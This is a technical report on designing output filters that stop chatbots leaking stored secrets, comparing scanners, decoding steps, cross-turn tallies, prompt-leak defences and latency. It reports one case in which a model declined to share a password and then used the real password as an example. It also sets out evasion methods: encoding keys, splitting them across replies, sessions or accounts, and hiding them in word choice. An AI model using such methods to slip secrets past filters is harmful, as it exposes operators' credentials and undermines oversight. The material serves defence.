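The studies of scanner accuracy mostly cover source code. Two recent ones by Hemanth Gorijala are more relevant to output filters because they cover text that a company's servers have already sent to the user's browser.

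*SecretSifter* (Gorijala, 2026) compared nine scanners on 198 values from the JavaScript files of 56 web applications. The AI model Claude Opus 4.7 found most of the values, a model from another company checked them, and a human analyst added more. The table shows five of the scanners with their default settings.

| Scanner | Values found | False alarms | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
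| SecretSifter | 158 | 24 | 79.8% | 86.8% |
| TruffleHog | 71 | 8 | 35.9% | 89.9% |
| SecretFinder | 63 | 1,402 | 31.8% | 4.3% |
| Titus | 40 | 11 | 20.2% | 78.4% |
| Nuclei | 7 | 0 | 3.5% | 100% |

SecretFinder and TruffleHog found about the same number of values, but SecretFinder raised 175 times as many false alarms. Its general patterns for UUIDs, 32-digit hexadecimal strings and Base64 matched the hashes that build tools put into file names. SecretSifter sets its entropy threshold at 3.5, low enough for most 32-digit hexadecimal keys to pass, and then discards candidates that have no suitable label nearby or that match a list of known noise.

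SecretSifter's lead is much less impressive than it looks, partly because Gorijala wrote the tool and designed several of its rules with the same organisation's credentials in mind. Of the 198 values, 37 are encrypted blocks that SecretSifter can decrypt and the other scanners ignore by default. Without those blocks, SecretSifter found 121 of 161 values (75%) and TruffleHog found 71 (44%). Another 40 of the 198 are identifiers that are not secret by themselves. When Gorijala gave four of the other scanners six extra rules for formats common in that organisation, the best of them did about as well as SecretSifter on the unencrypted values.

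That last result is the most useful for Tern. Six rules closed most of the gap between a general scanner and one built for the organisation. Tern's developers know which services it uses, so they can look up each service's key format and write a rule for it. This would take an afternoon and would probably improve recall more than replacing the scanner.

*Secrets That Survive Everything* (Gorijala, 2026) reports a related test on the same organisation. The test covered about 2,000 of its web assets, and 113 of them sent working credentials to the browser despite passing every scan the organisation ran before release. Of the 194 credentials collected from these assets, the best scanner that read only the files found 36.6%, and the best that also checked content as the page ran found 77.8%. All nine scanners together found 86.1%, and only a person reading the code found the other 27 credentials.

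Several scanners run together therefore still missed about one credential in seven. Both studies cover one company with an unusually large number of Microsoft Azure keys, so the exact share missed would differ elsewhere. It could also be higher for a chatbot whose users try to disguise a key.

### Letting a language model judge the candidates

A broader pattern catches more keys but also raises more false alarms. Several research teams accept the false alarms and then use a language model to separate the real keys from the rest.

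Rahman, Wahab and colleagues (2025), in *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models*, used a public collection of 97,479 strings that 761 regular expressions matched in 818 GitHub repositories. Human reviewers confirmed 15,084 as secrets, so the patterns alone had a precision of about 15%. Rahman and colleagues gave a model each string with 200 characters of surrounding code and asked whether the string was a secret.

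Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, had an F-score of 0.41 before it was trained on 24,000 labelled examples and 0.985 afterwards. In testing, the trained model missed 37 of 1,500 secrets and wrongly flagged four of 1,500 harmless strings. It took about 0.19 seconds per candidate on a high-end graphics card. GPT-4o, a much larger model, scored 0.94 with a few examples in its prompt and no training on the task.

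These are excellent results for the sorting step. But every string in the test had already matched a pattern, so the results don't show how many secrets the whole system would find. A key that matched none of the 761 patterns would never have reached the model. Rahman and colleagues also drew their training and test samples at random from one pool, so code from the same project could appear in both, which may have made the test easier.

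*Argus* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a more elaborate system for the same job. TruffleHog supplies candidate strings, and a group of language-model agents examines each string, the text around it, and the places elsewhere in the project that refer to it. On 97 cases, Argus achieved 96.4% precision and 94.6% recall at a total cost of $2.21. It made only five mistakes in this small test, so a few more or fewer would change the percentages noticeably.

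With only its first level active, Argus was right in 76.3% of cases. Adding the surrounding text raised this to 77.3%, and adding the rest of the project raised it to 94.9%. Nearly all the improvement came from checking how the project used the key, for instance whether the payment code loaded it. A chat reply has no project around it, so an output filter can use only the first two levels.

### From source code to chat replies

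Wang and colleagues also checked 2,000 of the alarms that TruffleHog raised on a large sample of public repositories. Fewer than 3.4% were real leaks. The rules for GitHub and GitLab tokens produced 72.4% of all the alarms, and many of those were for hashes that Git uses as labels. GitHub designed its new token format to end this confusion, but a scanner that still looks for the old format mistakes these hashes for tokens.

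Chat replies contain plenty of such strings, depending on what the chatbot is for. A coding assistant often prints hashes, file checksums and sample keys. Tern's chatbot prints tracking numbers, and perhaps a UUID for each photograph of a delivered parcel. A UUID has 32 hexadecimal digits and four hyphens, and the hyphens count as a third class of character. By a rough calculation, about a quarter of random UUIDs would also reach 3.8 bits and trigger ByteChef's balanced setting. If one reply in five contained a UUID, the filter would flag about 5% of harmless replies.

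Exempting everything that looks like a UUID would solve this, but the filter would then miss keys from issuers that use UUIDs as keys, as npm did. Tern's application has just retrieved the photograph's identifier from the order record, so it can tell the filter to ignore that exact value. The filter would still flag any other UUID.

Real secrets are also rarer in chat. Suppose Tern used the model trained by Rahman and colleagues, with the same 97.5% recall and a false-positive rate of 4 in 1,500. In their full collection, where about 15% of candidates were secrets, about 98% of its alarms would be correct. If only one in a thousand candidates from Tern's chatbot were a secret, about 27% of its alarms would be correct. That is still workable if the filter only redacts, but the estimate is based on four false alarms in source code. The false-positive rate could easily be several times higher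 in chatbot replies, which may contain different kinds of harmless string. Tern's developers would have to measure it by running the filter on a few weeks of stored replies without blocking anything.

The surrounding words are also less trustworthy in a chat than in a repository. In a repository, a comment such as "example only" is good evidence that a key is harmless, and Argus and the model trained by Rahman and colleagues both learned or were given rules to that effect. In a chat, a user can get the language model to present the real key as a made-up example, and a filter that relies on context may then let it through. A checksum doesn't depend on the surrounding text, so the filter should withhold any string with GitHub's prefix and a correct checksum, even if the reply calls it an example.

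## How can a filter see through encodings and across turns?

A filter can decode a reply and run its rules again on the result, and it can keep a record of what earlier replies disclosed. Both methods need limits, because decoding can multiply the amount of text to check and false alarms accumulate as the record grows.

### Decoding and scanning again

The filter can work through a reply like this:

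1. Make a clean copy of the reply. Replace unusual Unicode forms of letters with ordinary ones, delete invisible characters, and convert Markdown or HTML into the text that the customer will see.
2. Run the rules on the clean copy. For exact matching, also search a second copy without capitals or separators.
3. Look for stretches that could be encoded, such as a long run of Base64 characters or hexadecimal digits.
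4. Decode each stretch. If the result is readable, put it where the encoded stretch was.
5. Treat the result as a new reply and go back to step 1. Stop when nothing is left to decode, or at a set limit on rounds, text or time.
6. If encoded text is left over when the limit is reached, withhold the reply.

Steps 1 and 2 are canonicalisation. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes wide copies of Latin letters for East Asian text. A conversion called NFKC turns these into ordinary letters. It doesn't merge letters that only look alike, such as the Latin and Cyrillic "a", so the filter needs a separate table for those. Formatting can also hide a key accidentally. Truffle Security's *TruffleHog Release Notes* (2026) announce a decoder that turns HTML into plain text before scanning, because workplace tools can split a secret between formatting tags or put invisible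 characters inside it.

The order of the steps matters. Base64 treats "d" and "D" as different characters, so a filter that lowercases all text first can no longer decode it. If the filter deletes underscores first, the rule for strings starting with "tern_" stops working. The filter therefore uses the second copy in step 2 only for exact matching.

Putting the decoded text back in its place (step 4) also matters because detection often depends on the surrounding text. According to comments in the source code of keyhog, a small open-source scanner, an earlier version checked each decoded string by itself and recovered only about 30% of the encoded credentials in its tests, because many rules also look for a label such as "api_key" nearby. Surrounding text helps a filter recognize names too. "The sender is VG9tYXN6IFdpZWxhbmQ=" becomes "The sender is Tomasz Wieland", which is the kind of sentence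 spaCy was trained on.

### What current scanners decode

Gitleaks can do all this, but decoding is off by default (a depth of 0), according to its *README.md* for version 8.26. If the developer sets a higher depth, it decodes percent-encoding (the form used in web addresses), hexadecimal runs of at least 32 characters and Base64 runs of at least 16, and repeats until it finds nothing new or reaches the set depth.

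Leon's *Secret Scanning Encoded and Archived Data* explains that TruffleHog automatically tries to decode every substring that looks like Base64, then searches the results. TruffleHog also reads UTF-16, a two-byte way of storing text, and Unicode escapes such as \u0061 for "a". The scanner described in Mondoo's *Decoding and Validating Secrets* undoes one layer of Base64, hexadecimal, URL encoding or gzip compression, and only on request.

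Secrets scanners increasingly decode text by default. *Introducing Betterleaks, an open source secrets scanner by the author of Gitleaks* (Rice) presents a successor to Gitleaks that handles secrets encoded two or three times without any special setting.

Chatbot filters that reuse these scanners may not include their decoding step. The Bifrost gateway uses 222 default rules from a later version of Gitleaks. One rule matches a Base64-encoded JWT, but the manual doesn't mention general decoding or joining replies together. A developer can check whether Bifrost decodes Base64 in a minute by sending an invented key through it in that encoding.

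The minimum lengths let some short encoded secrets through. The second half of Tern's key, k4HwB8sNf3Yd, takes 16 characters in Base64, just long enough for Gitleaks to decode. In hexadecimal it takes 24, which is too short. A six-digit access code is also too short in Base64, at eight characters. keyhog also skips short runs, on the grounds that they are too small to hide a credential. That is reasonable for API keys, but access codes and surnames can fit in short runs.

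For a secret it already has, the filter can instead encode the secret once, in advance, and search each reply for the result, so no minimum length is needed. Leon gives the example of Amazon's access keys, which start with "AKIA", or "QUtJQ" in Base64. A GitHub search for those five characters returned more than 4,000 results. Most were not valid keys, but plenty were.

Base64 complicates this slightly because it encodes characters in groups of three. At the start of a text, "tern_Q" becomes "dGVybl9R". If a space comes first, the groups shift by one character and " tern_" becomes "IHRlcm5f". The filter therefore needs three encoded versions of each secret, one for each position in a group where the secret can start.

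### What each layer costs

Undoing repeated Base64 takes little computation. Each round of encoding makes the text about a third longer, so each round of decoding makes it about a quarter shorter. Tern's key takes up 40 characters after one round of encoding, 56 after two and 1,900 after fourteen, so a fifteenth round would not fit in a 2,000-character reply. Even with fourteen rounds to undo, the reply and all its decoded versions together are less than four times as long as the reply alone. This fits the statement in Gitleaks' manual that decoding adds very little to scanning time.

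The amount of computation grows much faster when a filter tries many kinds of decoding on the same text. keyhog has 14 decoders, including one that reverses the text and one that tries all 25 shifts of the alphabet. One string can therefore produce up to 38 new ones, and two rounds can produce 1,444, not counting duplicates. keyhog stops after 1,000 results, 64 megabytes of text or 50 milliseconds.

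One version of keyhog put each decoded string back into a copy of the whole file, so a 156-kilobyte file with about 1,800 candidate strings produced roughly 280 megabytes of text and took about 15 seconds to scan. keyhog now keeps only 512 bytes on each side of the decoded string. Its developers also tried to save time by skipping any text without Base64 or hexadecimal runs, but this missed about 7% of the credentials in one set of tests because they used other encodings.

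When keyhog reaches a limit, it stops decoding and scans what it has. This is harmless in a code scanner, since large files often contain nested encodings for innocent reasons. In a chat, however, a user could ask for enough encoded filler to reach the limit before the filter gets to the key. Tern's help desk never needs to send nested encodings, so it can withhold such replies without harm, as step 6 requires. A coding assistant would need a higher limit.

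### False alarms from decoding ordinary text

Any long enough English word can look like Base64. The word "responsibilities", for example, has 16 letters, so Gitleaks would try to decode it. Its first two letters stand for the bits 101011 and 011110. The first eight bits make 10101101, or 173, but the highest code for a printable character in ASCII (the basic set of English characters) is 126. Gitleaks accepts only printable ASCII, so it leaves the word unchanged. Twelve random bytes would all be printable only about seven times in a million. GitGuardian's *Base64 Generic high entropy secret* similarly describes a detector that looks inside Base64 only when the content is Unicode text.

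Shifting or reversing the alphabet has no such safeguard, because the result is always printable. If the filter checks 30 extra versions of each reply, accidental matches with six-character pieces of Tern's key rise from about 0.7 per million replies to about 21. Accidental matches with eight-character pieces are still practically impossible.

The filter should apply only exact matching and rules for known prefixes to shifted text. An entropy rule gives shifted text the same score as the original, so running it again adds nothing, and NER may mistake a shifted word for a foreign name.

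Betterleaks uses a different test to tell words from keys, which could also help a filter choose what to decode. It measures how efficiently a tokenizer (the program that divides text into tokens for a language model) compresses a string. Common words become a few long tokens, while random strings become many short ones. Unlike entropy, this measure depends on the order of the characters. Rice reports that it found 98.6% of the secrets in a public collection, compared with 70.4% for entropy. These are his own figures, and he gives no false-positive rate, so they don't show that the method is better overall.

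### Keeping a record of earlier replies

The memory that a filter needs for a divided key can be simple.

A rolling buffer stores the most recent replies, say the last 10,000 characters, as one text without spaces or punctuation. The filter adds each new reply to the end and searches the whole buffer. If one reply is "tern_Q7mVx2LcR9tZ" and the next is "k4HwB8sNf3Yd", the buffer joins the two halves and the exact rule matches.

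But a chatbot rarely sends half a key by itself. If the second reply is "The rest is k4HwB8sNf3Yd", the buffer contains "Therestis" between the halves, and the rule doesn't match. The buffer also fails if the halves arrive in the wrong order, or if 10,000 characters of ordinary conversation separate them.

A running tally avoids these problems. For each registered secret, the filter records which characters have been revealed, counting only runs of at least four consecutive characters. It blocks any reply that would bring the total to 12 or more. The order of the pieces, the distance between them and the surrounding words don't affect the total. The first half of Tern's key contains 12 of the 24 random characters, so the filter blocks it immediately. If the model sends six characters at a time, the filter allows the first reply and blocks the second.

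The table assumes that the buffer looks for all 24 random characters in a row.

| How the key comes out | Rolling buffer | Tally |
|---|---|---|
| Two halves, nothing else in either reply | blocks the second | blocks the first |
| Two halves, each inside a sentence | misses | blocks the first |
| Four pieces of six characters, in sentences | misses | blocks the second |
| One character per reply, nothing else | blocks the last | misses |
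| Descriptions, such as "it begins with a capital Q" | misses | misses |

The filter can run the tally on the buffer as well as on each reply, which would also catch the key when it comes out one character at a time. The filter has to decode the text before either check, or a Base64 copy of each half would get past both checks.

Memory across replies lets the filter look for four-character pieces of a key, which are too short to block on safely in a single reply. By the same estimate for random text as before, a 2,000-character reply has about a 0.28% chance of containing at least one of a given key's four-character pieces by accident. Blocking replies over a single piece would therefore cause about 2,800 false alarms per million replies. The tally requires three separate pieces, and fewer than five in 10,000 sessions of 50 replies would contain that many by accident. Three-character pieces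 are too short even for a tally, because a session of that length would usually contain three of them without any leak.

A tally can confirm an attacker's guesses, as can any filter that reacts to partial matches. Once the tally is nearly full, a reply containing one more correct piece is blocked, so the attacker learns that the guess was right. Tern should therefore end the session and replace the key as soon as a tally blocks a reply. False alarms are rare enough to justify the inconvenience.

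The tally also works only for registered secrets, so only the buffer can help with an unregistered one, such as another company's key in a courier's note. The buffer could extract the random-looking strings from each reply and join just those. The filter should check the joined text only against rules for known prefixes, because an entropy rule would flag two harmless tracking numbers placed end to end as a key.

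### Reading the whole exchange

Neither memory catches a hint such as "it begins with a capital Q". To recognise that as a leak, a filter has to interpret the reply, and usually the question too. The reply "yes" is harmless after "Has my parcel arrived?" but reveals information about the key after "Is the next character a digit?"

A language model can act as this kind of filter if it receives the reply, the request and the earlier turns. In January 2026, Anthropic described classifiers that judge a reply together with its request, though they were designed to stop dangerous information rather than protect stored secrets. For Tern, a model would be most useful for what rules cannot cover, such as yes-or-no questions about a key or the clock repairer who sent an anonymous gift. Wording in the conversation can sway the model, so the exact rules should run separately and the model should not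 be able to overrule them.

### An older version of the problem

In the late 1990s, attackers could get past network intrusion detection systems by dividing strings. These systems searched network traffic for strings that occurred in known attacks, but networks carry data in packets, so an attacker could split a string across two packets. The systems began to reassemble packets before searching them, just as a rolling buffer joins replies before a filter searches them.

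Reassembly was harder than expected because, when overlapping packets contained different data, some computers kept the earlier version and others the later. The detector might therefore reconstruct a different text from the one the target received. One solution was normalisation, in which a device on the route rewrote the traffic so that it could be interpreted in only one way.

Tern can do the same by having the filter send the customer the clean copy it checked instead of the original. Hidden characters and ambiguous formatting then never reach the customer. Reassembly is harder to imitate, because packets carry sequence numbers that fix their order, while a customer can ask the chatbot for the pieces of a secret in any order.

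### What a new session erases

A buffer or tally usually belongs to one session, so both start empty when the customer opens a new session. With the limit of 12, the model can disclose two five-character pieces in each session, so three sessions are enough for all 24 characters.

Linking the tally to the customer's account closes this gap only until the customer opens another account. Tern could make that harder by requiring a tracking number for each account, so that every new account needs another parcel. It could also keep one tally per key across all customers, but then accidental matches accumulate quickly. If Tern sends 10,000 replies a day, about 28 of them will contain a four-character piece of the key by chance. Six-character pieces turn up by chance only about once in five months, so a shared tally could count those. A key split into four- or five-character pieces across several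 accounts would still get through.

The two kinds of memory store very different information about customers. A buffer contains whatever the chatbot wrote, including addresses and telephone numbers. During a session this adds little risk, because the application already keeps the earlier turns to send to the model. The filter should use the server's copy of those turns, since a customer could alter a copy sent from the browser. If Tern keeps the buffer after the session to link it with later ones, it creates another store of personal data that can leak, and European data protection law limits how long Tern may keep that data.

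A tally for Tern's key needs only 24 bits per customer and contains none of the conversation. Anyone who stole it would learn which positions in the key had leaked, but not the characters. A tally is therefore the better choice for long-term memory.

### Does memory stop leaks in practice?

The most direct evidence is still the memory experiment by Jain and colleagues. The overall drop in successful attacks, from 31 of 54 to 17, hides a large difference between the three tasks:

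| Task for the defending model | Attacks that succeeded without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| Keep an account number out of a list of tasks | 13 of 18 | 1 of 18 |
| Protect a previous user's password | 13 of 18 | 11 of 18 |
| Ignore forged review scores for a paper | 5 of 18 | 5 of 18 |

Nearly all the improvement came from one task, which did not involve a stored secret. The attacker's instructions also still said, wrongly, that each attempt would meet a fresh session. When the instructions took the defender's memory into account, the attacker succeeded in only 8 of 54 contests, but the same instructions succeeded in even fewer, 2 of 54, against a model without memory. Giving a model memory can therefore help the attacker as well as the defence, because both can build on the shared conversation.

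Little of this applies to a filter. A model can use memory to refuse a request that resembles an earlier one, while a filter would use it to combine the pieces of a secret already revealed. The password task also counted a leak only if the reply contained the exact password or a hidden marker, so a plain string search with no memory would have blocked every leak it counted. The experiment suggests that earlier turns contain useful information, but it did not test whether a filter can catch a divided secret.

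In the same work, the main scoring counted 108 successful attacks in 945 contests. A broader check counted 152. It searched the whole output, including quotations and refusals, and standardised Unicode characters and the separators in card numbers. Of the 44 extra cases, 40 came from two tasks in which the main scoring covered only certain fields or ignored text near a refusal.

Some of the extra cases were real disclosures, but others only repeated a string the attacker had supplied and so revealed nothing new. In one contest that both checks counted, Claude Opus 4.6 declined to share a password, then explained how web addresses encode special characters and used the real password as its example. A filter should therefore never skip a reply because it begins with a refusal. The broader check did no general decoding and did not reconstruct partial secrets, so the true number of leaks may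 be even higher.

### Watching the questions instead

In *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026) present AdvGuard, a defence that keeps a record of the user's messages. It has no access to the replies or the system prompt, so it is not an output filter, but it could run alongside one.

AdvGuard works in three stages:

1. A small language model scores each message by itself and blocks it if the estimated risk is above 0.8.
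2. AdvGuard turns each remaining message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and links it to the most similar earlier message if the two are close enough. Someone who keeps rewording the same request creates a growing cluster. A statistical test picks out clusters with unusually strong links once they contain at least 30 messages.
3. A neural network examines how the messages in such a cluster are connected and decides whether it looks like an attack or like ordinary editing and follow-up questions. If it looks like an attack, AdvGuard blocks the rest of the session.

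When Nayan and colleagues mixed attack messages into real multi-turn conversations, AdvGuard caught all of them and wrongly flagged between 1.3% and 3.4% of harmless messages. The first stage alone caught 69%. In a separate test on other collections of attacks, it alone caught at least 95%, so how much memory helps depends on the attacks. The false-positive figures also need checking, because a comparison of the three stages lists none for two of the same three sets of conversations.

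Even a 2% error rate would be a problem for Tern, because one wrong decision by the last stage ends a customer's session. If errors were independent, about 18% of honest ten-message sessions would contain at least one. The real share is probably lower, since errors tend to cluster in the same conversations.

AdvGuard is designed for long, repetitive attacks by automated tools, so its memory also wouldn't help much with a key divided in two. The customer needs only two questions, while the second stage starts after 30 related ones. Until then, the only protection is the first stage, which checks each message separately. AdvGuard also clears its memory periodically, for example once a day, and Nayan and colleagues exclude attackers who use several accounts.

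They also ran two such tools against AdvGuard and several other defences on four small open models. The table shows how often the attacker recovered the whole system prompt.

| Defence | Whole prompt recovered |
|---|---|
| None | 74–98% |
| Filter that removes prompt text from replies | 9–33% |
| AdvGuard | 1–9% |
| PromptKeeper | 0–3% |

The second row qualifies the perfect score in the experiment by Deep and colleagues. A filter that only removes copied text stopped most of the attacks but far from all, probably because the tools reconstructed the prompt from altered text.

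PromptKeeper, which does read the replies, did best. It tests statistically whether a reply's probability under the model points to a leak. If so, it discards the reply and has the model answer again with a dummy system prompt, so the customer still gets an answer and the attacker has nothing to extract. But the model writes the new answer without the operator's instructions. If PromptKeeper flagged a reply to a Tern customer by mistake, the customer would get an answer written without Tern's refund rules.

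Yang and colleagues found that this happens often. They tested PromptKeeper on three open models with system prompts like those in real applications, and had a language model score the results from 1 to 10. Compared with instructions in the prompt, PromptKeeper roughly halved the leakage score on two models (about 2.5 against 5.3 to 6.4) but barely changed it on the third. It also made ordinary replies less useful on all three, with usefulness scores of 4.0 to 5.6 against 6.0 to 7.6.

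They attribute this to PromptKeeper's assumption that harmless replies have similar probabilities. The probabilities of replies to open-ended questions vary much more, so it flags many of them as leaks. PromptKeeper looks so much better in Nayan and colleagues' table because they did not measure its effect on ordinary replies. It also protects the system prompt as a whole. For a single key, a tally takes less computation and is much less likely to flag a harmless reply.

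### Why some transformations will always get through

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) give two mathematical reasons to think that a filter could not catch everything, even with many decoders and a long memory. Both use time-lock puzzles, which are encrypted messages that take little computation to seal but a set amount to open.

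Their main theorem concerns filters that check the user's messages. If time-lock puzzles exist and the filter runs much faster than the model, then for some models no such filter can tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Roughly speaking, the harmful request is hidden in a puzzle that the model has time to solve but the filter doesn't.

The theorem about output filters makes a different assumption, that neither the filter nor the model can consult the definition of harm. Under this assumption, Ball and colleagues show that for any model there could be another model, and a definition of harm, such that no efficient filter can tell the second model's harmful replies from the first model's ordinary ones. This holds even if the filter has more computing time than the model. They point out that where harm is easy to recognise, an output filter is trivial to build.

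Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes*, which reported the work in December 2025, presents it as a limit on every filter that uses less computing power than the model. The theorems show only that some models can get past such filters, not that every chatbot can. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model in their proof behaves in a contrived way, but reply that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often turned into real attacks. The article also describes a test in which other researchers disguised requests with a simple cipher and got them past the filters of several commercial chatbots, so the gap in computing power matters even without advanced cryptography.

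Checking a reply for Tern's key is much easier than judging harm in general, because the filter has the key and can search for it in a fraction of a second. It can just as quickly check for versions of the key made with a fixed list of encodings, applied up to a fixed number of times. The theorems don't rule out a filter that is guaranteed to block all of those forms.

The guarantee covers only the transformations on the list. A model that can run code can apply a different one that takes longer to undo than the filter's time limit allows, while the customer has hours to decode the result. Having the key doesn't always help the filter, because if the transformation includes random choices, the filter can't compute the result in advance.

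Tern can still restrict what a reply may contain. Any disguised copy of the key must carry about 143 bits. The filter could withhold every string that is neither an ordinary word nor a value from the customer's order, which would stop most disguises without identifying them. The model could then hide the key only in its choice of words. If Tern also limited the chatbot to ten fixed sentences, each reply would carry at most 3.3 bits. Leaking the key would then take at least 44 replies, though a six-digit access code would take only six.

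## How much time can a filter take when it runs as a separate service?

An output filter slows down every reply, because nothing appears on the customer's screen until the filter has finished. If the filter runs as a separate service, the reply also has to be sent to another computer and may have to queue there. The latency budget is the time a check may add before the delay harms the application. Suppose Tern's model generates 50 tokens a second, so a 160-token reply takes 3.2 seconds. A check that takes 100 milliseconds (ms) makes the wait about 3% longer, which few customers would notice. But an agent that made forty short model calls in a row, each with its own check, would take four seconds longer.

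### Where the time goes

Part of the delay comes from sending the reply to the filter and the verdict back over the network. Within one data centre, this usually takes a millisecond or two. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip between London and a data centre in Virginia, about 6,000 kilometres away, takes at least 60 milliseconds. Opening a new encrypted connection normally adds two more round trips, so the application should keep a connection open.

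If the filter is busy, the reply then waits in a queue. In the standard model of a single worker, where requests arrive at random and some checks take much longer than others, the average time from arrival to verdict is

$$\frac{S}{1-\rho},$$

where *S* is the average time for the check itself and ρ is the share of the time that the worker is busy. A check that takes 20 ms on an idle worker takes 40 ms on average when the worker is busy half the time, and 200 ms when it is busy 90% of the time. A filter can therefore seem fast in testing and become ten times slower on a busy afternoon, with no change to its code.

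The computation comes next, and its length depends on the detector. If no answer arrives within the time limit, the application may retry, but the first attempt has already used its full limit. With a limit of 60 ms per attempt, a second attempt that takes 20 ms finishes 80 ms after the first began.

### Why the slow cases matter

If 98 of 100 checks take 20 ms and the other two take one second, the average is about 40 ms, even though no check took close to 40 ms. Engineers therefore usually quote percentiles. The median is the time within which half the checks finish, and the 90th and 99th percentiles (P90 and P99) are the times within which 90% and 99% finish. Here the median and P90 are both 20 ms, and the P99 is one second.

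If 1% of checks are slow, a customer who receives ten replies in a session has a nearly 10% chance of at least one slow check. Delays are also more common when a filter has to wait for several checks on each reply. If five parallel checks each finish on time 99% of the time, all five do so only about 95% of the time (0.99⁵ ≈ 0.951). For all five to finish on time 99% of the time, each would have to do so 99.8% of the time. These figures assume that the checks are slow independently. If they share one overloaded machine, they will tend to be late together, and the share of replies for which all five finish on time will be closer to 99%.

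Many delays are unrelated to the text of the reply. *Failure Atlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) describes a bug in the LiteLLM gateway in which a routine health check ran a database query that blocked all other work in the process until it finished. Systems often run such health checks every ten seconds or so. Any request that arrived during the query, even a short one, had to wait.

### Serial, parallel and staged checks

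A filter with several detectors can run them one after another, all at once, or in stages, where fast rules run first and a language model checks only the doubtful cases. Suppose Tern's rules take 5 ms, its name recogniser takes 35 ms and a language model takes 60 ms, and that 5% of replies are doubtful.

| Design | Median | P99 | Model calls per 1,000 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serial | 100 ms | 100 ms | 1,000 |
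| Parallel | 60 ms | 60 ms | 1,000 |
| Staged | 40 ms | 100 ms | 50 |

The staged design has the lowest median latency and needs only a twentieth of the model calls. It doesn't speed up the slowest cases, because a doubtful reply still goes through every check in turn. The P99 would improve only if fewer than 1% of replies were doubtful. Tern can combine the designs by starting the model as soon as the rules find something doubtful, while the name recogniser is still running.

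Staging can also lower recall, because text that the rules miss never reaches the model, so the rules have to be broad. A customer may also be able to infer that the rules found something doubtful in a reply if it regularly arrives 60 ms late. One measurement would reveal little, because the time the language model takes to write varies by much more than that, but many repetitions might reveal the delay.

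Avinash, Pareek and Hada (2025) complain in *Protect* that chains of separate checks make applications slower and less reliable. They work for a company that offers an alternative, but they are right about checks that run one after another, because the delays and risks of failure add up. For the filter described below, Uber's engineers considered running a fast similarity search before a language model. They found this design accurate but rejected it because they would have had to maintain two systems, including a database of examples for every chatbot. That objection is weaker for a secrets filter that starts with a string search, which needs only a list of secrets and formats.

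### From microseconds to half a second

The simplest checks take almost no time. In *Autonomous Topology Mutation*, Sidik, Levi and Kimhi (2026) timed a regular-expression check for API keys, bank accounts and similar data. It averaged about 0.24 ms over 10,000 calls, with a 99th percentile between 0.35 and 0.40 ms. The check ran inside the application's process with a dummy language model, so these times exclude network and queueing delays. Sending the text to a separate service and back, even in the same building, would take several times as long as the check.

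Protect AI's *Secrets Scanner* gives timings for a component of LLM Guard, a toolkit of chatbot checks. The scanner uses the detect-secrets library to look for keys in users' messages, and the same code could check replies. On an ordinary Amazon server, it took 29.75 ms on average over only five runs on a 60-character text, with a P90 of 83.84 ms and a P99 of 132.45 ms. Judging from the average and percentiles, four runs took just under 3 ms each and one took about 138 ms. The slow run was probably the first, when the library had to load. The scanner therefore normally takes about a tenth of its published average on a short text, and Tern could avoid most of the slow start by sending the filter a test message before real ones arrive. The page also lists about 2,017 queries per second, but that figure is really characters per second, because it is the 60 characters divided by the average time.

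Name recognition takes longer. At the speeds spaCy's developers publish, its large English model processes a reply of 2,000 characters, or about 330 words, in 33 ms on an ordinary processor. The transformer model takes about 480 ms on the same processor and 88 ms on a graphics processor. Software often reaches such speeds only when it processes many texts together, so a single reply may take longer. Presidio's own recognisers add more time, which Tern would have to measure.

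| Check | Typical time | P99 |
|---|---|---|
| Regular expressions, same process | 0.24 ms | 0.35–0.40 ms |
| LLM Guard's secrets scanner, 60 characters | about 3 ms once loaded | too few runs to tell |
| spaCy, large model, 330 words | 33 ms | not published |
| spaCy, transformer, graphics processor | 88 ms | not published |
| spaCy, transformer, ordinary processor | 480 ms | not published |
| Uber's language model, one message or reply | 19–25 ms | 77–104 ms |
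| Rahman and colleagues' trained model, one candidate string | 190 ms | not published |

These figures come from different machines and texts, so only the large differences are meaningful. Surprisingly, in Uber's row, a language model with 30 billion parameters has a lower typical time than spaCy's large model.

### How Uber's filter stays under 100 ms

*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that Uber runs on its customer-facing agents. The filter checks each user message before the agent receives it and each reply before the user sees it, and it blocks anything outside the agent's job, such as medical advice from a ride-booking assistant. Its list of forbidden replies includes disclosures of confidential information, but the published tests do not measure how well it catches secrets.

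Uber's engineers wanted each call to the filter to finish within 100 ms at the 90th percentile (P90). They tried models from OpenAI and Anthropic but could not consistently meet the target because of the network and the outside companies' servers. They then chose Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model they could run on their own machines. On a single processor, at 5 to 50 queries a second, they measured a median of 19 to 25 ms and a P90 of 57 to 61 ms. The P99 rose from 77 ms to 104 ms and passed 100 ms at 30 queries a second.

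Uber's filter is fast mostly because it only has to write one token, which means either "allow" or "block". A language model reads its whole input in one pass and then writes its answer one token at a time, and for a chatbot the writing takes most of the time.

Reading is also quick, because about 93% of each input is the same instructions and policy. The server stores the results of processing that part and reuses them, so in an input of 1,000 tokens the model has only about 70 new ones to read. The server can reuse results only up to the first token that differs, so the fixed part has to come first and the customer's text last. A router sends each request to a machine that already has the right results stored.

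The filter's latency also depends on the model. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token. In Pal and colleagues' comparison, its median latency was 95 ms, against 170 ms for an 8-billion-parameter model that uses all its parameters for each token. A 3-billion-parameter model was faster, at 81 ms, but approved only 49% to 67% of legitimate requests, while Qwen3-30B-A3B approved 99% to 100%. Pal and colleagues do not explain why Qwen3-30B-A3B's median fell from 95 ms to about 20 ms in the later tests. The later figures exclude network and application time, and the changes to the servers probably account for some of the remaining difference.

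The filter also rejects any input longer than 4,096 tokens before it reaches the model, so that one very long text doesn't delay the others. This affects 2.1% of Uber's traffic. Uber reports that the filter wrongly blocks less than 1% of legitimate messages, a figure that apparently excludes these rejections. If a filter for secrets let over-long replies through unchecked, a customer could get around it by asking for a very long reply. Tern can prevent this by limiting the chatbot's replies to a length the filter can read.

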